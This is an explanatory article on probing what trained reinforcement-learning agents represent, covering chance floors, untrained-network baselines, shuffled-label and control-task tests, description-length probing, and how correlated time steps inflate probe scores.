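# Untrained baselines and chance floors for probing what trained agents represent

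## What a probe of an agent measures

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries in its internal activity. A researcher runs the network, records that activity, and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict some property of the network's input or surroundings from it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to language studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Researchers have since probed agents that play video games, navigate mazes, fly simulated drones or move robot arms, to find out what the agents have learned about their environments.

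A probe can easily predict a property well even if the agent never learned to represent it. The probe may have learned to compute the property itself, or the data may make the property easy to guess. The property may also be directly readable from the agent's input, or decodable from any network with the same architecture, trained or not.

### The agent and its hidden state

An agent is a system that receives observations, keeps an internal state and chooses actions in an environment. The environment has a true state at every time step, but the agent usually observes only part of it, such as a camera image or the few grid cells in front of it. If the missing part matters for the next decision, the environment is partially observable, and the agent has to act on the history of what it has seen and done. This history grows without limit, so most such agents compress it. *Reward Structure Shapes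 the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) describes the internal state of a recurrent network as an approximation to the summary of history that an optimal agent would need.

A recurrent network computes its state from the previous state and the new observation, and picks an action from the result:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

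Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $h_t$ is the hidden state, a vector of perhaps a hundred or a few hundred numbers. In an agent without recurrence, $h_t$ is whatever the network computes from $o_t$. The policy $\pi$ turns hidden states into actions.

Both $F$ and $\pi$ depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and collects rewards, and an optimiser adjusts the weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely, often over millions of steps. An untrained network has the same architecture and still turns every observation into a hidden state, but its weights have not been adjusted for the task.

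The policy also produces the data for the probe. An agent's next observation depends on its last action, so two agents in the same maze soon see different things, whereas a researcher can show two language models the same sentences. This difference in data can have a sizeable effect on scores. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) probed an image network with random weights on frames from 22 games. Its mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at best 1, was 0.44 on frames from random play and 0.38 on frames from a trained player. The network was untrained in both cases, so the difference came from the data. For the same reason, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which followed an agent through its training on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, used a new dataset for every stage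 at which it probed the agent.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

The researcher runs the agent for many episodes (complete runs from start to finish) and stores the hidden state at each step of interest. The researcher then labels each stored state with the value of a feature, meaning a property of the environment or its history, such as the agent's position or the colour of an object it passed earlier. Simulators make this labelling easy. For example, Anand and colleagues read the positions of players, balls and enemies from the game console's 128 bytes of memory.

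Next comes the fit. The agent's weights stay fixed, and only the probe learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the linear form as

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters and $g$ converts the weighted sum into a prediction, for instance a probability. Some episodes serve for the fit and the others for the test. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, used 70% and 30%, and kept every episode wholly on one side of the split. The probe's performance on the held-out episodes is the probe score.

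Three measures of probe performance are common. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the probe gets right. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to features with two values. It equals the probability that the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 means no information and 1 means a perfect ranking. R² applies to quantities such as position or distance, and equals one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the mean. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the mean, and negative values are worse.

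Most probes are linear because a more powerful probe can compute the answer itself. A large network could learn to locate the player in a video game from raw pixels, so its success would not be evidence about the agent. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the values already in the hidden state. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes under that name.

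A linear probe can miss information that is present in a nonlinear form, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, so a low linear score is only weak evidence that the information is absent. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) reports an example from probing a network's memory for a maze's wall layout. Reading the layout requires accounting for the agent's position, which a linear probe could not do, and accuracy kept rising until the probe had four layers.

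A high probe score also needs interpreting. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score depends on the probe, the network and the data used to train each, and the score alone does not show how much each of these contributed.

### A cue, a corridor and a score of 95%

At the first step of an episode, a hypothetical agent sees a red or a blue square. The square disappears, the agent walks ten cells down a grey corridor, and at the junction it earns a reward for turning left after red or right after blue. After training, it nearly always turns the correct way. A researcher records its hidden state on arrival at the junction in 1,000 episodes, fits a linear probe for the colour on 700 of them, and tests it on the other 300. The probe predicts the colour correctly in 285 of the 300 test episodes, an accuracy of 95%.

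Real versions of this task, usually called T-mazes, are a standard test of memory. In *ALER*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a corridor of length ten, with a two-valued cue in the first observation only. They also proved that with $K$ equally likely answers, an agent without memory cannot choose correctly more than $1/K$ of the time, which is one half here. A recurrent network makes it possible for an agent to remember the cue but does not guarantee it. In a related task with a cue and a T-junction, Malegaonkar and colleagues found that three of their five memory architectures stayed at chance level, 0.49 to 0.50, until the researchers added a bonus for exploration. Remembering can also be less reliable over longer distances. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), agents that learned by imitating an expert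 held a two-valued cue reliably over 20 cells, but over 40 to 80 cells only three to six of every eight training runs produced agents that did so.

The hypothetical agent may have learned to remember the cue, but several less interesting explanations also fit the 95% result.

The labels might be unbalanced. If 95% of the episodes show red, a probe that always predicts red scores 95% without using the hidden state. AUROC would expose this, since a constant prediction ranks nothing and scores 0.5. The probe might also memorise. Suppose the environment contains only twenty corridors, each with its own wall pattern and always the same cue. A flexible enough probe can learn which colour goes with each pattern, and it passes the test because the same twenty corridors appear there. Correlated time steps cause a similar problem. If the agent lingers at the junction, and the researcher stores every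 step and then splits the steps at random, most test states have a nearly identical state from the same episode in the training set, with the same label. The probe can then score well just by recognising the episode.

A sliver of the red square might also still be visible from the junction, in which case the hidden state contains the colour because the agent's current input does.

Behaviour can reveal the cue more subtly. If an agent drifts to the left wall after seeing red, its view at the junction will show that wall close by. A probe could then decode the colour from a hidden state that holds only the present view, because the agent's position now depends on the colour. The coming turn also reveals the cue, since a hidden state that leads to "left" must differ from one that leads to "right". *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*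 (2026) reports probes of a simulated drone's recurrent memory. The next action was the easiest to decode, with a score of 0.91 against 0.80 to 0.86 for the drone's own position. The paper's explanation is that the policy selects the action from that same hidden state.

The architecture may also retain the cue without any training. A recurrent network mixes each new observation into its hidden state, so a trace of an early input can last for many steps even with random weights. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) makes the broader point that with enough random features, a linear probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing. The last explanation to consider is learned memory, where training has shaped the weights to carry the colour down the corridor because the reward depends on it.

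| Explanation of the 95% | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Unbalanced labels | Chance floor: the score from always guessing the commoner colour, or from shuffled labels |
| A probe that memorises | Control task: the same probe on arbitrary, meaningless labels |
| Correlated time steps | Splitting and shuffling by whole episode |
| A cue still visible | Observation baseline: the same probe on the view at the junction |
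| Behaviour that gives the cue away | Observation baseline with position and past actions; paths from a mechanical agent, whose fixed rule ignores the cue |
| An architecture that retains any input | Untrained control: the same architecture with random weights, on the same paths |
| Learned memory | An agent trained on a task that does not need the cue; edits to the hidden state |

An untrained control network, which has random weights, might seldom reach the junction if it chose its own actions. Researchers get around this with replay, which means feeding a network recorded trajectories whose actions it did not choose. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) used replay to obtain an untrained agent's memory, moving the agent along the trained agent's path.

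Several of these explanations can each account for part of the score. If the two colours are equally common and an untrained network on the same paths scores 80%, then chance accounts for 50 of the trained agent's 95 points, and the input and architecture account for another 30. The remaining 15 points are the training gain, the trained agent's score minus the untrained control's. This gain is a real effect, but much smaller than the 95% score suggests.

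### Present, learned, used

"The agent represents the cue" can mean three things. It can mean that the hidden state contains information about the cue, so someone could use it to predict the colour better than chance. It can mean that training put the information there, which can't be established by probing only the trained network because the claim concerns the weights before and after training. Or it can mean that the agent uses the information, so changing only the part of the hidden state that carries the colour would make the agent turn the other way.

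Some of these can be true of a network without the others. A random network can carry the colour without having learned anything. A trained agent can learn to hold the colour, perhaps because its training also rewarded it for predicting old observations, and still steer by an arrow on the floor. An agent can also use information that training never put into its hidden state. If we freeze a random recurrent network and train only the layer that picks actions, that layer may learn to read a trace of the cue that the architecture kept by accident.

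An agent can also have good information about a process and still control it poorly. Allchin trained agents to steer a string of symbols toward a required ending while the environment chose some of the symbols at random. On one such task, a probe recovered the true state of the process with accuracy 62 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common state, but the agent achieved only 41% of the best possible success rate.

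*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of all three claims on one robot policy, π0.5, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. A linear probe decoded task progress, the fraction of the job still to go, with an R² of 0.95, so in the ordinary sense the information was present. Swapping "pear" for "apple" in the instruction barely changed the probe's reading, so the reading probably depended on how the scene looked and not on which job the robot had to do.

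The vision-language model underneath the policy already carried some of the signal before any training on robot data, and the versions trained on robot data carried much more. A large part of the gain therefore came from robot training. But the underlying model had already been trained, so the comparison doesn't show how well a probe would score on a network with random weights.

Then they edited the activity in the first layer of the policy's language model to raise the probe's estimate of progress by a fifth of the task. The readings of probes on later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not shift toward those of the later stage. They conclude that progress can be read from the policy but cannot be used to steer it. The result is consistent with a policy that ignores the signal but does not prove that it does, because the edit tested only the direction the probe found, and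 the policy may use another. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) documents this problem in a small transformer. Ordinary least-squares probes decoded the target, but edits along their directions did not have the expected effect. When the researchers instead selected probes by the success of their edits, the edits mostly worked.

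## Chance floors from class frequencies, shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe score of 95% means little until we know the chance floor, which is what the same probe would score if its input carried no information about the feature. The floor is one divided by the number of possible answers (50% for a red or blue cue) only if the answers are equally common.

### Class frequencies

Suppose a probe predicts whether an agent stands next to a wall, and the correct answer is "yes" at 70% of the test steps. A coin toss gives an accuracy of 50%. Guessing "yes" at random 70% of the time gives 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Always guessing "yes" gives 70%, which is called the majority floor, and no method that ignores the hidden state does better on average. The researcher should pick the most common class from the training episodes, because the probe isn't fitted to the test labels either.

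The majority floor can be far above uniform chance. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge how responsible or blameworthy a story character was on a four-level scale. A uniform guess would be right 25% of the time, while always giving the most common level was right between 26% and 60% of the time, depending on the kind of story and the question.

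Balanced accuracy is one way to remove this dependence. It is the probe's accuracy on each class's cases, averaged over the classes. A constant guess gets every case in one class right and every other case wrong, so with $K$ classes it always scores $1/K$. If a probe for the wall feature has an ordinary accuracy of 85%, but gets 94% of the "yes" cases and 64% of the "no" cases right, its balanced accuracy is 79%.

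Another way is to rescale ordinary accuracy so that the majority floor becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}}.$$

With a majority floor of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.85, recovery is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5, so the probe makes half as many errors as the majority guess. The 95% accuracy in the corridor example gives a recovery of 0.9 if red and blue cues are equally common, 0.5 if 90% of the cues are red, and 0 if 95% are. Research on agents that must track a hidden automaton (a machine that moves between a few unobserved states) uses this scale.

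Recovery becomes unreliable when one class dominates. If guessing the majority class gets 196 of 200 test cases right and the probe gets 197, a single case accounts for the whole recovery of 0.25.

### Positions, speeds and distances

For a continuous feature, the simplest guess that ignores the hidden state is the mean, and R² is zero when every prediction equals the mean of the data being scored. An ordinary least-squares probe cannot score below zero on its own training data, because setting its weights to zero and predicting the mean is always an option. It can score below zero on new episodes, because a probe with several hundred weights and a few hundred training episodes will fit chance patterns in those episodes, which can make its predictions less accurate than the mean. Even a constant prediction can score below zero if the training and test means differ. Suppose the test distances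 are 2, 4 and 6 and the probe always predicts the training mean of 5. Its squared errors sum to 11, those of the test mean sum to 8, and R² is 1 − 11/8, or about −0.38.

Negative values should stay in the results. If a researcher replaces them with zero before averaging over many features, the features without any signal contribute only zeros and positive values that arose by chance, so the average comes out above zero. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) explicitly keeps negative values when using R² to measure how well a model predicts its own later hidden states.

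### Shuffling the labels

A floor from class frequencies is a single number. It doesn't show how far above it a probe might land by luck, which depends on the probe, the number of episodes and the size of the hidden state. A label-shuffling test, or permutation test, measures this directly:

1. Fit the probe on the real labels and record its held-out score, $s$.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that each hidden state receives a label from somewhere else in the data. When neighbouring time steps resemble each other, shuffle by whole episode.
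3. Fit a new probe on the shuffled data, with the same split, settings and tuning, and record its held-out score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, which gives scores $s_1, \dots, s_B$.
5. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : s_b \ge s\}}{B + 1}.$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling, which is one of the possible arrangements, and keeps $p$ above zero. If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real score, $p$ is 0.001. With only 19 shuffles, $p$ cannot go below 0.05.

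This procedure tests whether the labels and the hidden states are independent. A small $p$ is evidence that they are not, and so that the hidden state carries some information about the feature. An untrained network can easily give a small $p$ too, and so can the raw camera image. The test also doesn't show whether the agent uses the information.

Beating the shuffles doesn't guarantee beating the majority floor, either. A flexible probe fitted to shuffled labels mostly fits noise, so on new episodes it may guess each class about as often as that class occurs, which would score about 58% on the wall feature. A probe that scored 65% on the real labels could then beat every shuffle and still do worse than always guessing "yes".

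A tiny effect can also be statistically significant if the test set is large, because chance variation in accuracy shrinks as the number of episodes grows. With two equally common classes and 10,000 independent test episodes, an accuracy of 51.5% gives a $p$ of about 0.001, but the recovery is only 0.03, meaning that the probe removes 3% of the errors expected from guessing. With 100 test episodes, an accuracy of 58% gives a $p$ of about 0.07, although the recovery is 0.16, five times as large. The $p$ value should therefore be reported with an effect size.

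Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used shuffled labels differently, as a unit of measurement. They studied latent world models, which are networks that compress observations into a hidden state and predict how that state will change under the agent's actions. They trained three such models (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and then fitted a nonlinear probe for each physical quantity. For every quantity they also fitted a control probe to shuffled targets and tested it on the true ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then expressed each error as a percentage of the control's:

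$$\epsilon = 100 \times \frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{probe}}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{control}}},$$

where MAE is the mean absolute error. A probe can learn little from shuffled targets except a typical value, so 100% is roughly the error of a constant guess. The scale makes errors in degrees comparable with errors in metres per second.

Position errors were between 0 and 7% in most conditions, and velocity errors were between 3 and 22%. On the cart-and-pole task, TD-MPC2 and LeWM had velocity errors of 10 to 11% with three video frames at a time. With a single frame, which cannot show motion, the error rose to about 130%. An error above 100%, like a negative R², means the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean. When the researchers added the true velocities to the input, the error fell to between 1 and 2%.

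The control probe received the true physical state, which is three to six numbers, whereas the world models' hidden states had between 192 and 1,536. The control therefore gives a sensible scale for the errors, but it doesn't measure how easily a probe could fit noise in the hidden states.

Yu and colleagues describe random projection as a test of compression, though researchers sometimes treat it as a chance floor like shuffled labels. They used both controls when probing five language models for facts about the characters, such as whether someone had acted intentionally. When they shuffled the training labels, balanced accuracy stayed near 50%. For the random projection, they left the labels alone and multiplied each hidden state by a random matrix that reduced it to 64 numbers. A probe on those numbers can still do well, because each is a weighted sum of the original values and much of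 the information survives. Subtracting its score as "chance" would therefore subtract real information about the feature.

### Control tasks

Shuffling labels doesn't detect a probe that memorises, like the one that learns which colour goes with each of the twenty wall patterns. Shuffling the colours across episodes removes these pairings from the training data, so the shuffled score falls to chance however good the probe is at memorising.

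Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for whether a probe can memorise its labels. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the internal activity of ELMo, a language model. Because words recur, a probe could learn a list of words and their usual tags without finding any grammar in the network. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn at the frequencies of the real tags, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. These labels are meaningless but consistent, so a probe can predict them on new sentences only if it has memorised which tag goes with each word.

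Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These were the results for parts of speech, in per cent:

| Probe and layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first trained layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units, first trained layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units, first trained layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
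| Linear, second trained layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layer over trained word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than twenty points on the nonsense tags. Its high score on the real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's score. Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity, but dropout, a common method that randomly switches off units during training, did not improve it reliably. On the harder task of linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically, one nonlinear probe had a selectivity of −0.7, meaning it was slightly more accurate on the nonsense version than on the real one.

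A control task must assign one fixed random label to each type. If every occurrence got its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new data, and the control would be just another way of shuffling the labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task more loosely, as random labels on inputs. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the original two steps, drawing a random tag for each word and then relabelling the whole corpus with those tags.

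An agent's hidden states have no vocabulary and rarely repeat exactly, so a researcher building a control task has to choose something discrete to label. It must recur in both the training and the test episodes, and a probe must be able to use it to look up the answer. Examples are the maze layout, the agent's grid cell and its exact view. In the corridor example, the researcher uses the wall pattern, drawing a random colour for each of the twenty patterns, labelling every episode with its pattern's colour, and fitting the same probe. If the probe scores 95% on the real cue and 92% on the random colours, it could have got nearly all of its real score by recognising patterns. If it scores 55% on the random colours, memorising patterns is unlikely to explain its real score.

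Twenty random colours will match about half of the real ones on average, and sometimes many more, so the researcher should average over several draws. Agents also visit some cells more than others. If an agent spends 40% of its time in one cell, that cell's label largely determines the control task's majority floor, so the draws should match the real label frequencies counted over time steps, not cells. A simpler precaution, where the environment allows it, is to test only on layouts that never appeared in the probe's training data.

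Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task depends only on the probe. When the researchers replaced a trained language model with a random one, control accuracy dropped substantially under every probing method. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, the same linear probe memorised 65% of the random tags from one layer and 76% from another, which also suggests that control accuracy depends on the representation. This could be a serious problem for agents, because if the control labels depend on grid cells, the control task will be easy for a probe on an agent that has learned exactly where it is, and the measured selectivity will be lower. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on one network, and harder to interpret across networks.

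### Counting bits instead of errors

Description-length probing addresses the same concern without made-up labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, observe that two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and the labels, and who must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the hidden states. If a model that both sides share gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident and correct predictions require few bits.

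The receiver has to get the model too, and the online code charges for it indirectly. The sender transmits a first small block of labels at full price. Both sides fit the same probe to that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. They then refit on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ classes, $n$ labels and blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

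where $\theta_i$ are the probe's parameters after block $i$.

Encoding the colour labels for 1,000 corridor episodes takes 1,000 bits without a probe if there are two equally common colours. If a probe on one hidden state learns to give the correct colour a probability of 0.9 after 100 episodes, the total is 100 bits plus 900 times 0.152, or about 237. If a probe on another hidden state needs 500 episodes to do as well, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes reach the same final accuracy, but the colour is much easier to extract from the first hidden state.

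Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large nonlinear probe. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was modestly higher for real tags (97.5%) than for random ones (91.9%), but the online code needed 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the online code still needed more bits for them (302 kilobits against 173). The paper also tests a variational code, which explicitly includes the probe's weights in the code length, and the two codes agreed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the online code gave much tighter estimates.

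### Is it arbitrary to restrict the probe?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should not restrict probes at all. In their view, probing is an attempt to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing a representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a feature $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

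Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the feature before seeing the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average log loss of the probe's predictions, which can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the feature. The best probe gives the tightest bound, and a deliberately weak one just gives a worse estimate. On this view, it is a false choice to ask whether the representation encodes the feature or the probe has learned the task.

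The paper acknowledges that, by its own argument, a network's representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does if no two sentences produce the same vectors. The network computes the representation from the sentence, and computation can't add information about the feature. The same holds for an agent and its history of observations. With unlimited numerical precision, a random recurrent network that turned every history into a slightly different vector would lose no information, so mutual information could not distinguish it from a trained agent.

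The usual reply is that researchers want to know how easily the information can be extracted, not just whether it is there. Pimentel and colleagues agree that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction. Restricting the probe provides one, and an agent's architecture often gives some reason to choose a particular restriction. If the layer that picks actions computes only weighted sums of the hidden state, a linear probe can extract about as much as that layer can. If several nonlinear layers follow the hidden state, there is no equally natural limit, and description length has the advantage that it penalizes complex probes without ruling them out.

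In practice, both sides distrust high scores. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, another language model, with a control that used only the identity of each word. BERT yielded more information about parts of speech than the control in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also finds, in theory and in experiments, that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls.

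### A grid map decoded from a language model

Probe capacity had a large effect on accuracy in a 2026 experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model moved through grid worlds of 7×7 to 15×15 cells, and researchers tried to decode a map of each grid from the model's activity. A two-layer probe received the activity and the row and column of one cell, and predicted whether that cell was empty, a wall, the goal, the agent or padding outside the grid. It was right about 70% of the time, compared with about 39% for a linear probe.

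Neither figure should be compared with 20%, the accuracy of guessing uniformly among five classes, because a grid has many empty cells and only one agent. Padding can matter even more. A 7×7 grid padded to 15×15 has 176 padding cells out of 225, so if those cells were scored, always guessing "padding" would be right 78% of the time on such grids.

The researchers suggest that the linear probe did badly because the model may represent the grid nonlinearly. A simpler possibility is that the probe's own form limited its score. If it received the same inputs, it could only add a contribution from the activity to a contribution from the row and column, so it could not use the activity to look up a particular cell, even if the model stored every cell linearly. In that case, 39% is closer to a floor, the score available without reading the layout, than to a measure of linear information.

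The scores for single objects need to be checked for precision. The probe found 72 to 100% of the agent's true positions, but its precision was much lower because it often marked other cells, mostly nearby ones, as the agent too. These errors would hardly lower balanced accuracy. On a 15×15 grid, a probe that marks the agent's cell and four wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 99% for "agent or not" but a precision of 20%.

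The researchers did plot a random baseline for a separate probe that predicted the model's next ten moves, and the probe beat it for several steps. A useful floor for the map would be the same two-layer probe given only the row and column, since it could learn which positions tend to hold walls or padding without access to the model.

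## Why correlated time steps raise the chance floor

A permutation test that shuffles single time steps treats each step as independent evidence, but an agent's steps are rarely independent. A maze agent moves one cell at a time, so its position and distance from the goal barely change between steps. Its hidden state also tends to change slowly, partly because the observations do and partly because a recurrent network computes each state from the previous one. A thousand steps from one run may therefore hold no more evidence than a few dozen well-spaced ones.

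Two unrelated slow signals can also look related. If each one drifts and changes direction only once or twice in a recording, they will often rise or fall together by chance. The statistician Udny Yule named these "nonsense correlations" in 1926, using the example of mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a more recent example, a satirical 2021 report by the neuroscientist Guido Meijer that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

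Neuroscientists have studied this problem closely, and decoding a variable from recorded neurons is nearly the same procedure as probing a hidden state.

### Neurons that seemed to track value

An action value is the reward that an animal expects from an action. Many researchers had reported neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, whose firing tracked the value of one action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) tested whether slow drift in firing could produce the same result.

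A simulated learner chose repeatedly between two actions. The reward probabilities stayed fixed within each of four blocks of trials and changed between blocks, so the learner's action values rose and fell slowly. The simulation also included 20,000 neurons that had no connection to the task. Each neuron's firing rate followed a random walk, with the rate on each trial equal to the previous trial's rate plus a small random step. The standard analysis regressed each neuron's spike counts on both action values and classified it as an action-value neuron if exactly one of the two coefficients was significant.

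This analysis classified 42% of the random-walk neurons as action-value neurons, although chance should have produced just under 10%. It also identified 42% of the simulated neurons that did encode an action value, because noise obscured the signal in the rest. The percentage of significant neurons therefore could not distinguish the two populations.

Real neurons gave similar results. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired recordings with action values from unrelated simulations, and the analysis classified 36% of cells from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43% from the basal ganglia of rats as "action-value neurons". Doubling the number of blocks did not reduce these false positives. For a random walk, the false positive rate should rise with more trials, because the significance threshold tightens as if each new trial were independent.

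### Effective sample size

For a simple kind of slow signal, we can calculate how much evidence the correlation costs. In a first-order autoregressive series, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus fresh noise. If the series has a lag-one autocorrelation of $a$ (its correlation with itself one step later), its autocorrelation at a lag of $k$ steps is $a^k$. For two unrelated series of length $n$ with lag-one autocorrelations $a$ and $b$, the effective sample size for their correlation is

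$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(ab)^k} = n\,\frac{1 - ab}{1 + ab}.$$

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) traces this result to a 1935 paper by the statistician Maurice Bartlett.

Suppose a hidden unit and a feature each have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95 over 1,000 steps. Their product $ab$ is 0.9025, so the effective sample size is 1,000 × 0.0975/1.9025, or about 51. The standard error of the correlation under the null is then about 0.14, instead of the 0.03 we would get if the steps were independent. A correlation of 0.2 is about 1.4 standard errors from zero, which is not significant, but treating the steps as independent would put it at more than six. If both autocorrelations are 0.99, the effective sample size falls to about ten.

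The formula also shows that the problem arises only when both series change slowly. If the feature is redrawn at random on every step, $b$ is zero and all 1,000 samples count, however slowly the hidden state drifts.

The effective sample size formula holds only for unrelated series, so we can use it to test whether any relationship exists but not to put an error bar on a real one. It also applies to only a single pair of signals. A probe combines hundreds of hidden units, so there are many more chances that some drift will happen to match the feature. For probes, the effective sample size is best used as a warning, and the null should come from rerunning the probe.

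Autocorrelation can greatly increase false positives even when each test compares only two signals. Afyouni and colleagues correlated a brain-scan signal from one person with signals from 114 brain regions of another person. About 35% of the correlations were significant, against the 5% expected by chance. Correcting for autocorrelation reduced this to 2.6%.

### Leakage between training and test steps

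Correlated steps cause two errors in probing. One is leakage, which raises the probe's score directly. Suppose a researcher records twenty episodes of fifty steps and labels each episode with a random colour unrelated to anything the agent saw. The researcher then splits the 1,000 steps at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. About 91% of the test steps will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. If the states from each episode form a tight cluster, a linear probe with 200 weights can usually separate the twenty clusters by colour, however the colours were assigned, so it could score close to 100% on a meaningless label.

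Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, measured this kind of error in simulations. Each one had ten drifting neurons, 200 trials and an unrelated variable to predict. The variable was either binary, switching every 50 to 70 trials, or a continuous signal that drifted like the neurons. The table gives the share of simulations in which the neurons appeared to improve predictions on the test trials:

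| How the trials were split | Binary variable | Continuous variable |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Training on the past, testing on the future | 1% | 61% |

Consecutive blocks did not solve the problem because a drift can last longer than a block. A chance relationship that the model learned from the data on either side of a test block often still held inside the block. The same would be true of a single long run of an agent, even if the researcher cut it into segments.

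The usual remedy is to split by whole episode, as Allchin did. This works if episodes are independent, which requires the environment and the agent's memory to reset between them. If many episodes share a maze layout, the researcher should split by level instead. If an agent attempts the same task many times, all its attempts at that task should stay on the same side of the split.

### A null distribution that is too narrow

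Splitting by episode does not fix the other error, which is how far a score can stray from the floor by luck. If fourteen of the same twenty episodes are used for training and six for testing, the probe may get all fifty steps of a test episode right or all fifty wrong, because the states within an episode are so alike. A probe that gets four of the six test episodes right by luck scores 67%.

Shuffling single steps would make a score of 67% look like overwhelming evidence. With 300 shuffled test labels, chance scores have a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points, so 67% is almost six standard deviations above 50%. But if those labels amount to only six independent coin tosses, guessing gets at least four of the six right 34% of the time. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2024) explains that shuffling within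 a time series destroys its autocorrelation, so the shuffled data produce correlations that are too weak and the test gives too many false positives.

### Swapping whole episodes

A better null keeps each episode's labels in order and assigns the whole sequence to another episode. The hidden states and labels still change as slowly as before, and only the pairing between them differs. The researcher refits the probe after each swap, as in an ordinary permutation test. This null also exposes leakage. In the example with a random split of steps, a probe that recognises episodes would score just as high after the swap, so its original score would no longer stand out from the null scores.

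Harris found that the equivalent test on recording sessions gave the correct rate of false positives. It needs at least five sessions, which can be paired in 120 ways. Labels that stay constant within an episode leave fewer distinct arrangements. For example, three red and three blue episodes allow only 20, so the p-value cannot go below 0.05. Agents' episodes also vary in length, so the researcher may have to trim them or swap labels only between episodes of similar length.

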